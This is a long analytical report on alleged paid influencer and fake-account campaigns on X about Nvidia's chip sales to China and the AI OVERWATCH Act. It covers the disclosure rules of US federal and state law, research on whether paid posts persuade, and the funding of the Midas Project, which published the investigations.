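Koios had come up in an earlier scandal. BGNES's *Netanyahu's associates polish the image of Aleksandar Vucic's regime for a fee* relays an investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz into a campaign for Serbia's president. Using leaked documents from 2022, Haaretz reported that another company, Perception, devised the messages and Koios spread them through fake profiles. About 20 such profiles, along with news sites and blogs made for the purpose, were used to answer criticism of the client. Many of the profiles were created on the same date, and the same network of fake profiles followed most of them. One of Koios' founders used to head research and analysis in Israeli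 military intelligence. Koios described itself on its website as a fraud prevention firm.

This history makes Koios a plausible operator of fake accounts, but it doesn't involve Nvidia, and the Serbian campaign was much smaller than a network of 400 accounts. BGNES adds that companies like Koios delete profiles and other content once a job is done, which makes their networks hard to reconstruct.

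If Koios did close, the link is harder to interpret. Another company could have taken over its accounts, or former employees could have kept using them. In either case, old posts for one of Koios' clients would show who created an account but not who has used it to write about Nvidia since November 2025. Koios could also have formally closed but continued operating under another name.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Model Republic that the company had recently become aware of the accounts and was trying to identify their source, so far without success. This amounts to a denial, since Nvidia wouldn't need to search for the source if it had knowingly hired the operator. A lobbying contractor, an investor or a political ally could still have been behind the accounts without telling the company. It would also be odd for Nvidia to pay for crude insults against members of Congress from both parties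 when it needs their goodwill, though an operator paid by volume might not care.

### Comparing wording, links and account behaviour

Tracked links like those in Dowdell's investigation are the best evidence of coordination, because a shared campaign code connects posts that have nothing else in common.

Account behaviour is nearly as good if the accounts really are fake, because a single operator then controls what all of them write. But deciding whether they are fake takes judgement, as Cyabra's mistakes show. Similar wording is the weakest evidence of the three, because people who read each other's posts pick up the same phrases, and political parties and campaign groups routinely send talking points to their supporters. An unusual shared error, like the misspelt "AI", is stronger evidence, but few campaigns leave one.

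Tracked links are also the best evidence of payment, because Urban Legend's fees depend on them. Similar wording shows at most that people used the same text. In the soda case, the fee came to light because Sortor disclosed it, not because the posts were similar. Somebody probably paid the operator of the sockpuppets, since volunteers are unlikely to spend years on such unrelated causes. But a government or political group could also run fake accounts with its own staff, and it is possible that no influencer was paid.

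Each method also misses campaigns that another would catch. Urban Legend's creators write their own posts, so a search for repeated phrases could easily miss them. A flat-fee campaign with a script may leave many repeated phrases but no tracked link. An operator who runs all the accounts may not use tracked links either, because they have no need to work out which account got a click.

None of the three kinds of evidence identifies a client, because the client deals with the organiser off the platform. A tracked link leads to the marketing firm, shared wording leads at best to whoever wrote the text, and the behaviour of fake accounts leads to their operator. Even an exposed middleman may not be working directly for the client. Haaretz reported that in an earlier campaign to improve Qatar's image, Qatar paid another company, which hired Perception and Koios. It took leaked documents to connect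 Koios with its clients.

Nobody has shown that the same organiser was behind the January posts, the sockpuppets and the campaigns that Dowdell traced. The clues point to three different companies, Influenceable, Koios and Urban Legend, though the evidence against Influenceable is weak. The campaigns overlapped in time and often made the same arguments, but Nvidia's position has enough wealthy and powerful supporters that several could have acted separately.

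Further research could check whether the sockpuppets promoted the same obscure articles as Urban Legend's creators within hours of publication, which would suggest a common client. Finding some of the January influencers in Dowdell's data would be weaker evidence, because people who sell posts often work for more than one firm.

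## What US law requires paid influencers to disclose

Most of the posts Dowdell found had no label. If the creators were paid for them, many readers would feel misled, but the posts may well have been legal. Federal law requires people to disclose payment when they promote products, and requires some groups to report what they spend on elections and lobbying. A paid post about export controls doesn't fit any of these rules well. The creators' duty to disclose would have been clearest if a foreign government had hired them.

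### The FTC's endorsement guides

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the agency applies that law to paid endorsements. The guides are an interpretation, not law, so in court the FTC would still have to show that a post was deceptive under the Act.

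An endorsement is a promotional message "for a product" that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser, even if the creator sincerely agrees with the client. The guides define "product" to include a service, brand, company or industry, so they could in principle apply to a post that praises Nvidia without mentioning anything a reader might buy.

Creators must disclose a connection with the product's seller if it might affect how much people trust the endorsement and a significant minority of the audience wouldn't expect it. The FTC (2025) says such a connection can include "the possibility of being paid". A creator on Urban Legend's terms would have to disclose the arrangement even if nobody clicked and the creator earned nothing. Creators must also disclose payment when they choose their own words. In one of the FTC's examples, a blogger who writes independent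 reviews of coffee makers has to tell readers that the blogger earns a share of sales made through links on the blog.

The label doesn't have to give the amount paid, but it must be hard to miss. Disclosing the connection only on a profile page, or behind a link that says only "more", isn't enough. Even a platform's own disclosure tool can be inadequate if its label is small and easy to overlook.

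The client, the creator and the marketing firm can all be liable. Clients should tell their endorsers to disclose, check that they do and act if they don't. A marketing firm can be liable for hiring and directing people who leave out the disclosure. Urban Legend's disclosure requirement would help the firm only if the firm also enforced it. Good-faith monitoring makes FTC action less likely, but the guides say it is "not a safe harbor".

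Fake negative reviews that a business buys about its competitors are not endorsements, but they can still be deceptive under section 5. The FTC gives the example of an exterminator who buys such reviews. The posts calling Anthropic "woke" would be closest to this example if a competitor had paid for them, but there is no evidence that one did.

The FTC generally can't fine anyone for a first violation of section 5, but it can order them to stop. It can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if they disobey the order, or if it had formally notified them that the practice was illegal.

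### The FEC's rules on paid internet posts

Federal election law requires disclaimers, which are statements of who paid for a message, on certain "public communications". Political committees, including super PACs, must include them whatever the message is about. Other people and groups must do so only if the message asks for political contributions or expressly advocates electing or defeating a candidate, with wording such as "vote for" or "defeat".

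Most internet posts are not public communications. The FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2024) extended the term to posts that someone has "placed or promoted for a fee" on another person's website or platform, but defined promotion as paying the website or platform to increase a post's reach. A post therefore needs a disclaimer if a super PAC pays X to boost it, but not if the super PAC only pays a creator to write it.

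The FEC deliberately left payments to influencers out of the rule. Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) quotes the FEC's explanation that the definitions do not apply where "an individual is paid to create or share political content". The law firm Covington reads the rule the same way in *Despite Political Divide, FEC Found Common Ground in '24* (2025). Before adopting the rule, the FEC received six substantive comments, three for covering promoted posts and three against. One opponent suggested limiting the rule to fees paid to a website or platform, and the final definition does much the same.

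The rules are stricter for television, where an ad that merely names a federal candidate shortly before an election can be an "electioneering communication" with its own disclosure duties. eCFR's *Electioneering communication*, from the official online code of federal regulations, limits the term to broadcast, cable and satellite, so a post on X doesn't count even if it names a candidate the day before an election.

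Separately, even people and groups that aren't political committees must report their spending on express advocacy once it exceeds $250 in a year, but this reporting doesn't inform readers when they see the post.

The FEC currently can't enforce any of these rules because it needs four commissioners to act and was down to two by October 2026, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the commission had been unable to meet on possible violations for 19 months, its longest stretch in half a century. Dozens of complaints will likely be dismissed. The Justice Department can still prosecute deliberate violations, but it rarely takes small cases.

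### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people whose paid work includes contacting members of Congress, their staff or senior officials on a client's behalf. A lobbying firm must register once a client pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 in a quarter. Registrants report every quarter on their clients, the issues, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and roughly how much money was involved. Congressional officials refer suspected violations to the US attorney in Washington. Civil fines can reach $200,000, and a knowing and corrupt violation is a crime.

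An appeal to the public, often called grassroots lobbying, doesn't count as a lobbying contact under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which exempts speeches, articles and other material distributed to the public or through the mass media. A company can pay 80 people to criticize a bill to their followers, and neither the company nor the people it pays have to register because of it. If one of them took money to phone senators' offices about the bill, the Act might apply.

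Companies that already lobby may choose to report their spending under the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes some appeals to the public. The reported total then includes spending on those appeals but doesn't show what the money was spent on. Nvidia's lobbying reports are therefore unlikely to show whether it paid influencers, even if it did.

### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

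The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), passed in 1938, covers people who work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, which can be a government, a political party, a company or an individual abroad. It applies to agents who try to influence the American public on government policy, even if they never contact an official.

Agents of foreign principals must register with the Justice Department within ten days, disclose their contracts and payments, and file copies of what they distribute. The material must carry a conspicuous statement naming the agent and the foreign principal. No other federal rule described here would require a post about chip exports to identify the client so clearly.

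Filings under FARA have exposed an influencer campaign before. SHOOTonline's *Paid social media influencers were not identified as being sponsored* describes how China's consulate in New York paid Vippi Media, a New Jersey firm, $300,000 to recruit influencers. Their posts lacked the ad labels that TikTok and Instagram require, but the firm disclosed the arrangement in filings with the Justice Department, so nobody had to analyse links to uncover it.

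The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) is harder to enforce when the payments are secret. In September 2024, federal prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that hired well-known right-wing commentators. They did not charge the commentators, who said they hadn't known where the money came from. A deliberate violation of FARA can bring up to five years in prison, but in February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to limit criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments. The Justice Department can still sue to make someone register.

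### X's own policy

X asks anyone who posts in return for payment or another benefit to disclose it clearly, for example with "#ad", and to follow the FTC's guides where they apply. The policy covers paid posts whether or not a court would call them commercial speech, so it is broader than federal law in this respect. Versions of the policy have also banned paid partnerships that promote political or social issues "for commercial purposes". If that ban applied to the AI campaigns, the posts would have broken X's rules even if they were labeled.

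Only X can enforce the policy, by removing posts or restricting accounts. It can't easily detect payments made outside the platform, and it has little reason to look for them. Breaking a platform's rules isn't illegal in itself.

### One post with different clients

Suppose a creator posts on X that Trump is right to let Nvidia sell chips to China. The post links to an article praising the sales but doesn't mention that the creator earns $0.60 for each visit. The table gives the likely result under federal law. X's policy would probably require a label in every case.

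| Client and message | FTC guides | Election rules | Lobbying Disclosure Act | FARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Disputed, probably no label | Nothing | Nothing for the post | Nothing |
| American nonprofit | Very probably no label | Nothing | Nothing for the post | Nothing |
| American nonprofit, and the post criticises a candidate by name | Very probably no label | Nothing | Nothing for the post | Nothing |
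| American nonprofit, and the post urges a vote for a candidate | Very probably no label | Spending report above $250, no label on the post | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chinese company that wants the chips | Probably no label | Nothing | Nothing for the post | Registration and a label, unless an exemption applies |
| Chinese government | Very probably no label | Nothing | Nothing for the post | Registration and a label |

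Lawyers could reasonably disagree about the Nvidia case more than any other. The argument for requiring a label closely follows the wording of the guides. The post promotes a company that sells the product and paid for the post, and many readers would take it for the creator's own opinion.

However, the guides interpret a consumer protection law. The FTC's usual test for deception is whether a practice is likely to affect a consumer's decision about a product. The post might affect readers' opinions about what Congress should do, but hardly any of them are deciding whether to buy an H200. The FTC's best-known influencer cases have concerned products and services such as video games, detox tea and online gambling.

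The Constitution also lets the government regulate commercial speech much more freely than political speech. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court treated a condom maker's pamphlets about sexually transmitted disease as commercial speech, even though they discussed an important public issue, because they were advertisements, they referred to specific products and the company had an economic motive for distributing them. If Nvidia paid for the post, it would have had an economic motive, and the H200 is a specific product. The main dispute would be whether an opinion article on export policy is an advertisement.

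California's Supreme Court defined commercial speech broadly in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered criticism of its factories with press releases and letters, and the court held that these could be commercial speech because the company made factual claims about its own business to an audience that included customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it without deciding the question, and the parties settled. Under the California approach, a false statement from Nvidia about its own safeguards against smuggling might be commercial speech. The opinion that chip exports will keep America ahead is much less like a claim about a product.

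A post purely about export policy is probably not a commercial endorsement, even if Nvidia paid for it. The FTC would have an easier case if the post praised Nvidia's chips as better than a competitor's. The campaign that promoted an interview with Jensen Huang might fall in between, because an interview with a chief executive can advertise the company as well as argue about policy.

If the payer is a genuine American nonprofit, the FTC Act doesn't cover it, because the Act applies to organisations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, which can include some trade associations. The FTC could still pursue the creators and marketing firms, which operate for profit. But its guides concern a creator's connection with "the seller of the advertised product", and a group like Innovation Council Action doesn't sell chips. If Nvidia had given the nonprofit money to pay for the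 posts, the FTC could argue that the seller was paying indirectly, but it would first need evidence that the money came from Nvidia.

The case for a label is even weaker for "Woke AI Exposed". If Consumers' Research paid creators to promote it, the nonprofit was paying for criticism of companies it doesn't compete with, and probably no federal rule would require a label.

A creator could call Brian Mast's chip bill a disaster for America without triggering any election rule, even if Mast were running for re-election. If the creator wrote "vote against Mast", the nonprofit paying the creator would have to report the spending, but the post still wouldn't need a disclaimer unless somebody also paid X to boost it. The same is true of a super PAC, except that it reports its spending whatever the posts are about.

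If the Chinese government paid the influencers, FARA would require registration and a label on the posts. A private Chinese company could try to use an exemption for activities that further genuine commercial interests and don't mainly serve a foreign government, arguing that it simply wants to buy chips. The Justice Department could answer that Beijing also objects to the restrictions and treats AI as a national priority, so the posts would promote the government's interests too. Lawyers could argue about this for a long time. A private company's agent can also avoid FARA by registering under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, but only if the agent does work which that law covers.

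Federal law bans foreign nationals from spending money on US elections, so a foreign client could not legally pay for a post urging a vote for a candidate, even if the post disclosed the payment. The client's nationality matters more than the contractor's. For instance, the pro-Nvidia fake accounts' alleged link to Israel would not by itself show that a foreign client paid for them.

### What the states have done

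Texas changed its rules after the Influenceable campaign for Ken Paxton. The Texas Tribune reported that the Texas Ethics Commission voted 7–0 in June 2024 to make social media figures disclose payment for political advertising. FOX 7 Austin's *Social media influencers must disclose political partnerships, ruling states* quotes the commission's chair, Randall Erben, calling the requirement "just an extension of our normal political disclaimer rules."

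Texas already required a disclosure statement on political advertising but exempted people who posted it online if they weren't candidates, officeholders or committees and had spent no more than $100 on it. The Texas Ethics Commission's *Adopted Rules* (2024) added the condition that the person did not post "in return for consideration". Since 8 August 2024, the exemption has not covered creators who take money. The Texas Election Code requires the statement to identify the payer or the committee or candidate behind the ad.

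But the Texas duty applies only to ads that expressly support or oppose a candidate or a ballot measure. A post praising chip exports would not qualify. The posts defending Paxton probably would not all have qualified either, because he was facing an impeachment trial, not an election. Texas deals with ads about legislation under a separate law, and the Texas Ethics Commission's *Adopted Rules* (2026) keep the two categories apart. The rules define lobbying as direct communication with officials and preparation for it, so paid posts to the public fall outside the Texas lobbying rules for much the same reason that they fall outside the federal ones.

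Since 2024, California has required creators to disclose payments from political committees for posts about candidates and ballot measures. The investigation into posts for Tom Steyer's campaign was an early test of that requirement. Some states, including Washington and New York, also treat paid appeals to the public as lobbying, but only on state or local matters, whereas export controls are federal.

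Private lawsuits may do more than regulators to enforce disclosure in ordinary advertising. Morgan Lewis' *The Internet Is Drowning in Secret Ads* (2026) summarises a Slate article from June on the rise in class actions against brands and influencers over undisclosed deals. The plaintiffs rely on state consumer protection laws and the FTC's guidance. They usually need to have lost money, for example by buying something they wouldn't otherwise have bought, so someone who only read a free article about Nvidia would usually have no claim.

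### The case for wider disclosure

In October 2025, Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that favours stricter campaign finance rules, asked the FEC to require disclaimers on political posts that someone pays an influencer to create or share. The group argued that voters have a right to know who is trying to influence their vote, and that a paid post misleads them more than an ordinary ad because it looks like a voluntary opinion. During the 2022 Senate race in Pennsylvania, John Fetterman's campaign paid the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi for a video that mocked his opponent, Mehmet Oz, and did not disclose the payment.

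Letting creators decide what to disclose doesn't work well. Priorities USA, a super PAC that supported Kamala Harris in 2024, expected to pay $5,000 to $15,000 per post and planned to let creators decide what to share about the payment. In 2025, another group offered Democratic influencers $8,000 a month under terms that reportedly required secrecy. The petition also cites a $350,000 payment by the Republican National Committee to a firm that connects candidates with conservative influencers.

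The FEC first exempted bloggers in 2006, partly because campaigns already reported what they paid them and it seemed unfair to demand more of bloggers than of other people campaigns paid. Campaign Legal Center replies that the reports now usually name an agency instead of the influencers. The Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to Village Marketing Agency, which doesn't appear to list its influencers, so nobody can match the money to a post. Creators are used to disclosure because the FTC already requires it when they are paid to promote products. The petition suggests exempting payments below a minimum amount, to spare people with small audiences.

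The petition makes a good case about elections, but granting it would have had little effect on the posts about chips. A super PAC would have had to label such posts whatever their subject, but Nvidia or a nonprofit would still have had to label only those that urged a vote or asked for contributions. A super PAC could hide its role by having an affiliated nonprofit order the posts.

The FEC can't grant the petition without a quorum. A Senate proposal summarised in Congress Docket's *Disbursements and activities subject to foreign money ban* concerns foreign money and large platforms that sell political ads. It seems unlikely to help with creators, because clients pay them without buying an ad from the platform.

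A law requiring disclosure of paid grassroots lobbying would be much more relevant. In 2007, the Senate voted 55–43 to remove such a requirement from a larger ethics bill. It would have made some firms report what clients paid them to mobilize the public on legislation. A similar law today might make a company like Urban Legend name its client, depending on how the law defined a paid appeal. Readers would still need a label on the post to know about the payment when they read it.

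### The free-speech case against it

Opponents of wider FEC rules worry mostly about people who aren't professional campaigners. Commenters told the FEC that covering promoted posts could discourage ordinary citizens from speaking. Citizens United (2023), the conservative group behind the Supreme Court case of the same name, urged the commission not to undermine the "Internet Exemption" for political activity online. When the FEC left influencers out of its rules, a Republican commissioner called the result "a win for free speech on the internet", according to Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023).

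This objection isn't very convincing against a rule that applies only to people who take money, particularly if small payments are exempt, since most citizens never receive $5,000 for a post. The Supreme Court has also accepted such requirements in elections. *Citizens United* (2010) allowed companies to spend on elections, but eight of the nine justices upheld the requirement for disclaimers saying who had paid.

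The objection is much stronger against a rule for policy posts. The First Amendment most strongly protects arguments about what the government should do. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio couldn't punish a woman for handing out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. In 1954, the Court had upheld an earlier federal lobbying law only by reading it narrowly to cover direct communication with Congress.

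It would also be hard to decide who needs a label. Newspapers pay columnists, think tanks pay researchers, and companies pay staff who defend them online, so a law covering everyone with a financial reason to discuss policy would be far too broad. If the law covered only social media posts, lawmakers would have to justify requiring a label on a paid post but not on a think tank's paid report. The best justification is probably that readers know a researcher has an employer but don't expect a commentator to earn money from a particular link.

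Requiring a short label such as "paid post" would restrict speech far less than requiring posts to name donors, and would be more likely to survive a court challenge. It would also tell readers less. The one labelled ad mentioned Build American AI, but even a post that does so doesn't have to name the group's donors.

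## Whether paid posts change opinion or policy

How much the missing labels matter depends partly on whether the posts worked. A paid post can change readers' minds, influence an official directly, or make a view look more popular within a party than it is. Dowdell set out to trace the posts rather than measure their effects, so most of the useful evidence comes from experiments on other messages and from what Congress did.

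### Followers, views and visits

The summary of Udinmwen's article describes the operation as "reaching 14 million followers". Adding up follower counts is a poor way to measure an audience. Someone who follows ten of the influencers is counted ten times, and some followers are bots or people who no longer use X. X chooses which posts to show each user, so most followers miss most posts. But X also shows popular posts to people who don't follow the author, so a post can occasionally reach far more people than the author has followers.

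If the 14 million followers are a total for about 80 influencers, each influencer has around 175,000 on average. In January, Model Republic examined 12 accounts that had attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act. Those accounts averaged over 760,000 followers, and the three largest had more than half of the total. The campaigns that Dowdell traced therefore seem to have relied on smaller accounts.

View counts, which X displays under each post, are a better measure. But X counts a view whenever the post appears on a logged-in user's screen, so one person can be counted several times, and someone who scrolls past counts as much as someone who reads it. *Political Relational Influencers* (Goodwin, Joseff and colleagues, 2023) notes that engagement is a common measure of an influencer's success. Engagement usually means likes, shares and replies, including angry ones.

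The number of visits to the promoted articles would be the best figure for these campaigns. Urban Legend should have it, because it pays per conversion, but nobody seems to have published total views or clicks for the AI campaigns. As an invented example, suppose one campaign's posts got a million views, one view in 200 led to a click and half the visitors read the article. That would be 2,500 readers, about one in every 100,000 American adults, and many of them would have agreed with the article already.

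### Experiments on persuasion

*How Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics* (Chmel, Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to date, which took place during the 2024 election. The researchers recruited about 4,700 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged them to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. They randomly assigned participants to creators who posted mostly, occasionally or never about politics. They also paid some participants for answering quizzes about the content, so that they would watch it.

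Paid participants who followed the progressive creators in the first two groups adopted more liberal policy positions around the time of the election. Mostly political creators had a greater effect on how participants rated the parties and voted. But participants trusted the mostly apolitical creators more, and each of those creators' political videos had a larger effect. This makes Build American AI's offers to lifestyle creators look sensible. The commentators who linked on X to articles about chips post about politics all the time, so each of their posts probably persuades fewer people.

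This is good evidence that influencers can change opinions, but the researchers paid people to watch months of videos from several creators. A single post with a link should have a much smaller effect. The opinion changes also appeared while the experiment was still running, so the study doesn't show how long they last after people stop watching.

Most of the AI campaigns promoted articles, and a good opinion article can be persuasive. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read one of five op-eds or none. They recruited over 3,500 members of the public online and a separate group of over 2,000 journalists, academics and policy professionals. The op-eds moved opinion on their subjects by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. Republicans and Democrats moved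 by similar amounts, and the professionals moved a little less than the public.

Participants in that experiment read the op-eds because researchers had asked them to. Getting people to read an article is harder for an influencer's client, which is presumably why clients pay for clicks. If each of the 2,500 readers in the invented example shifted by half a point, a national poll would not visibly change.

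Experiments on advertising are more discouraging for clients. Kalla and Broockman (*"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves*, 2022) studied four television ads by interest groups about immigration and transgender rights. They randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of ads on one of the two subjects and surveyed them while the ads were running or shortly afterwards. Voters remembered the ads, but three of them barely changed opinion, and the effect of the fourth disappeared within a day.

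Those subjects were familiar, and most people had already made up their minds about them. Few Americans have a firm opinion on whether Nvidia should sell the H200 to China, so an article about it may shift its readers' opinions more than an immigration ad would. But weak opinions are also easy to change back, and very few people will vote on the basis of chip exports.

The January posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act made a simpler appeal by presenting the bill as an attack on Trump. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, asked Americans about policies on which Trump had at different times taken both liberal and conservative positions. They told some participants that Trump supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held, especially those who approved of him or knew little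 about politics. So presenting a bill as anti-Trump could turn his supporters against it without any convincing argument about chips. But Trump could do the same with one post to a much larger audience.

### What a label would change

Labels that people notice can make paid messages less persuasive. Goodwin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought less of content once they recognised it as advertising, and found bloggers less credible if the bloggers seemed influenced by a third party.

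However, people often miss the label. In Wojdynski and Evans' *Going Native* (2016), which Goodwin and colleagues cite, 242 participants read a news page containing an ad that looked like an article. The ad carried a disclosure, whose wording and position varied, but only 17 participants recognised the article as an ad. Clear words such as "sponsored" helped, and so did putting the disclosure in the middle or at the bottom of the page instead of the top. A label on a short post is probably harder to miss than one on a full news page, but people scroll through posts quickly.

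The name of a dark-money group may not tell readers much even if they see it. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) compared election ads from candidates with ads from groups that participants had never heard of. The unknown groups' ads were more effective, but the advantage disappeared when participants learned who the groups' donors were. A label saying "paid for by Build American AI" might therefore have little effect on readers who don't know who funds the group. The experiment concerned candidates rather than policy. It also measured reactions soon after people saw the ads, so it doesn't show whether a disclosure still matters weeks later.

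### Officials who read the posts

A campaign about export controls may need to reach only a few people with influence over the policy. The Wall Street Journal has reported that aides show influencers' posts to President Trump. A commentator with 20,000 followers would then be worth paying if one of those followers works at the White House. But aides presumably choose posts that support what they already want the president to do. In that case, the aide may have more influence than the post, since the aide could have found another post with the same message.

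The clearest case of an official responding to one of these posts is David Sacks's one-word endorsement of Wall Street Mav's attack on the AI OVERWATCH Act, though nobody has shown that anyone paid for the post. Sacks had clearly seen the post and wanted others to see it, but it probably didn't change his mind. The H200 sales were his own administration's policy, and Al Jazeera's *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority* (2026) lists his pushback and the social media campaign as separate sources of opposition to the bill. If anything, the post helped Sacks by letting him endorse an attack on the bill's supporters without writing it himself.

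Messages from voters are better at changing legislators' votes. In Bergan and Cole's *Call Your Legislator* (2015), constituents phoned randomly chosen members of Michigan's legislature to ask them to support an anti-bullying bill. The calls made those members about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. An influencer with a national following could persuade some followers to call their own members of Congress. No count of calls to Congress about the AI OVERWATCH Act seems to be public, so nobody outside the congressional offices knows whether this happened.

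### The apparent opinion of a party

Politicians often misjudge what their voters want. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked thousands of candidates for state legislatures what share of their constituents supported various policies, and compared the answers with polling. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than the polling showed, and Republicans were furthest off. Part of the explanation seems to be that conservative citizens contact their representatives more often, and officials can mistake the people they hear from for their constituents as a whole.

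Paid posts could exploit this mistake. When a dozen well-known conservatives attack a bill within two days, a Republican congressman might reasonably conclude that the party's base is angry about it, even if most Republican voters have never heard of the bill. The posts could influence him without persuading those voters, and a client may care more about that influence than about clicks.

In January the apparent revolt didn't impress the committee that was considering the Act.

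### The AI OVERWATCH Act after January

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 21 January, six days after most of the posts. The vote was 42 to 2, with one member voting present, as Mollenkamp reported in *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Almost all of the committee's Republicans must therefore have supported the Act, even though influencers had spent the previous week calling it a Democratic plot.

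Mast chairs that committee, which probably helped. The bill also wrote some of the security requirements in the administration's own H200 rule into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), so a Republican could vote for it without rejecting everything Trump had done. Democrats had a different reason. They supported the bill after an amendment prohibited sales of the chips to China and other adversaries for two years, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026).

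Opponents of the sales were lobbying as well. On the day of the vote, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members to support the Act, along with a bill requiring a report on China's AI capabilities, which the committee passed 47–0. The committee's members generally seem to favour stricter controls. In April they approved several other export control bills 44–0, including one that would give the government ten years to prosecute violations, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The committee would therefore have been hard to turn against the Act, though the House as a whole may have been easier.

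The Act does not seem to have had its own floor vote in either chamber. Instead, its supporters attached it to the annual defence bill. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, got it into the Senate's version in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own defence bill, while the Senate's text was still the one its Armed Services Committee had approved (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Even a floor vote on a defence bill is weak evidence of support for one chip measure, because members are also voting on soldiers' pay, ships and hundreds of other things.

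Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include the chip measures, the first time he had signalled support for them, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Besides the ban on Blackwell-class chips, the version Faisal describes would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Congress had not voted on the final package by 4 December.

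### Why the Act's progress can't settle the question

Nobody knows what would have happened to the Act without the January posts. The committee ignored them and the Act is now close to becoming law, but they may have discouraged Republican leaders from giving it its own floor vote, or helped to keep the H200 out of the ban. However, most bills never get a floor vote, and attaching one to the defence bill is a normal way round this. If the Act had died, the effect of the posts would have been no easier to judge, because Nvidia and the White House opposed it too.

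The posts may also have backfired. Few people had heard of the bill before January, and the accusation that someone was paying influencers to kill it gave Mast a chance to promote the bill.

Direct lobbying is more likely than paid posts to be the main influence on chip policy. Huang met Trump to discuss export controls in December 2025, the same month Trump announced the H200 sales. Nvidia also lobbied that year, with the White House's support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defence bill. Congress left it out. Faisal reports that Banks told Huang at the hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the measure. When Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration again this September, Elizabeth Warren pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations, according to Mills.

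The president's position probably matters even more, since he can veto the defence bill. That may be why the proposed ban covers Blackwell chips but spares the H200, which he has approved. Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September while Senate Democrats pressed him over his dealings with Beijing, as Roll Call described in *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Negotiating with Xi gives Trump a reason to keep control of chip exports so that he can offer to loosen them, whatever influencers post.

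Nvidia also has less to lose than it did in January. Faisal reports that the company has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Huang's admission about smuggling came on the day Scott announced his support, so it can't explain why other legislators had already agreed to the measures.

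Clients keep paying for influencer campaigns, but this is weak evidence that the campaigns work. A client who receives a report of 20,000 visits doesn't learn whether any visitors changed their minds or any official noticed. The campaigns are also cheap. The $288,000 in the earlier invented example is less than 6% of the sum Banks mentioned. A company or donor with billions of dollars at stake could sensibly pay that much for even a small chance of influencing the president.

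## The publisher's interests and the charges against Anthropic's side

The Midas Project wants stricter oversight of AI companies, and many of the posts that Dowdell traced attacked people who want the same thing. The group therefore benefits if readers believe that someone paid for those posts. Its opponents reply that Anthropic and its backers spend far more on shaping opinion than the influencers could have cost. They are right that Anthropic's side spends more, although much of that money is easier to trace.

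### Who runs and funds the Midas Project

The Midas Project calls itself a watchdog that monitors leading AI companies so that AI benefits everyone, not just its developers. Tyler Johnston, who wrote Model Republic's two earlier investigations of pro-Nvidia accounts, founded it in 2024. Johnston had worked for The Humane League, an animal welfare group, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. Animal welfare groups often win concessions by threatening a company's reputation, and Johnston wanted to try the same tactic on AI developers.

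In late 2024 The Midas Project described its finances on Manifund, a website where projects ask for grants. Johnston was the only full-time employee. The group had about $50,000 in the bank and pending grants, and wanted another $119,000. Most of its money came from individuals, and its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some institutions had found its work too adversarial to support.

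Johnston admitted that its early campaigns achieved little. One asked an AI coding start-up to test its models for dangerous capabilities, and the company responded by publishing an acceptable use policy. Another was a petition accusing OpenAI of abandoning its safety mission.

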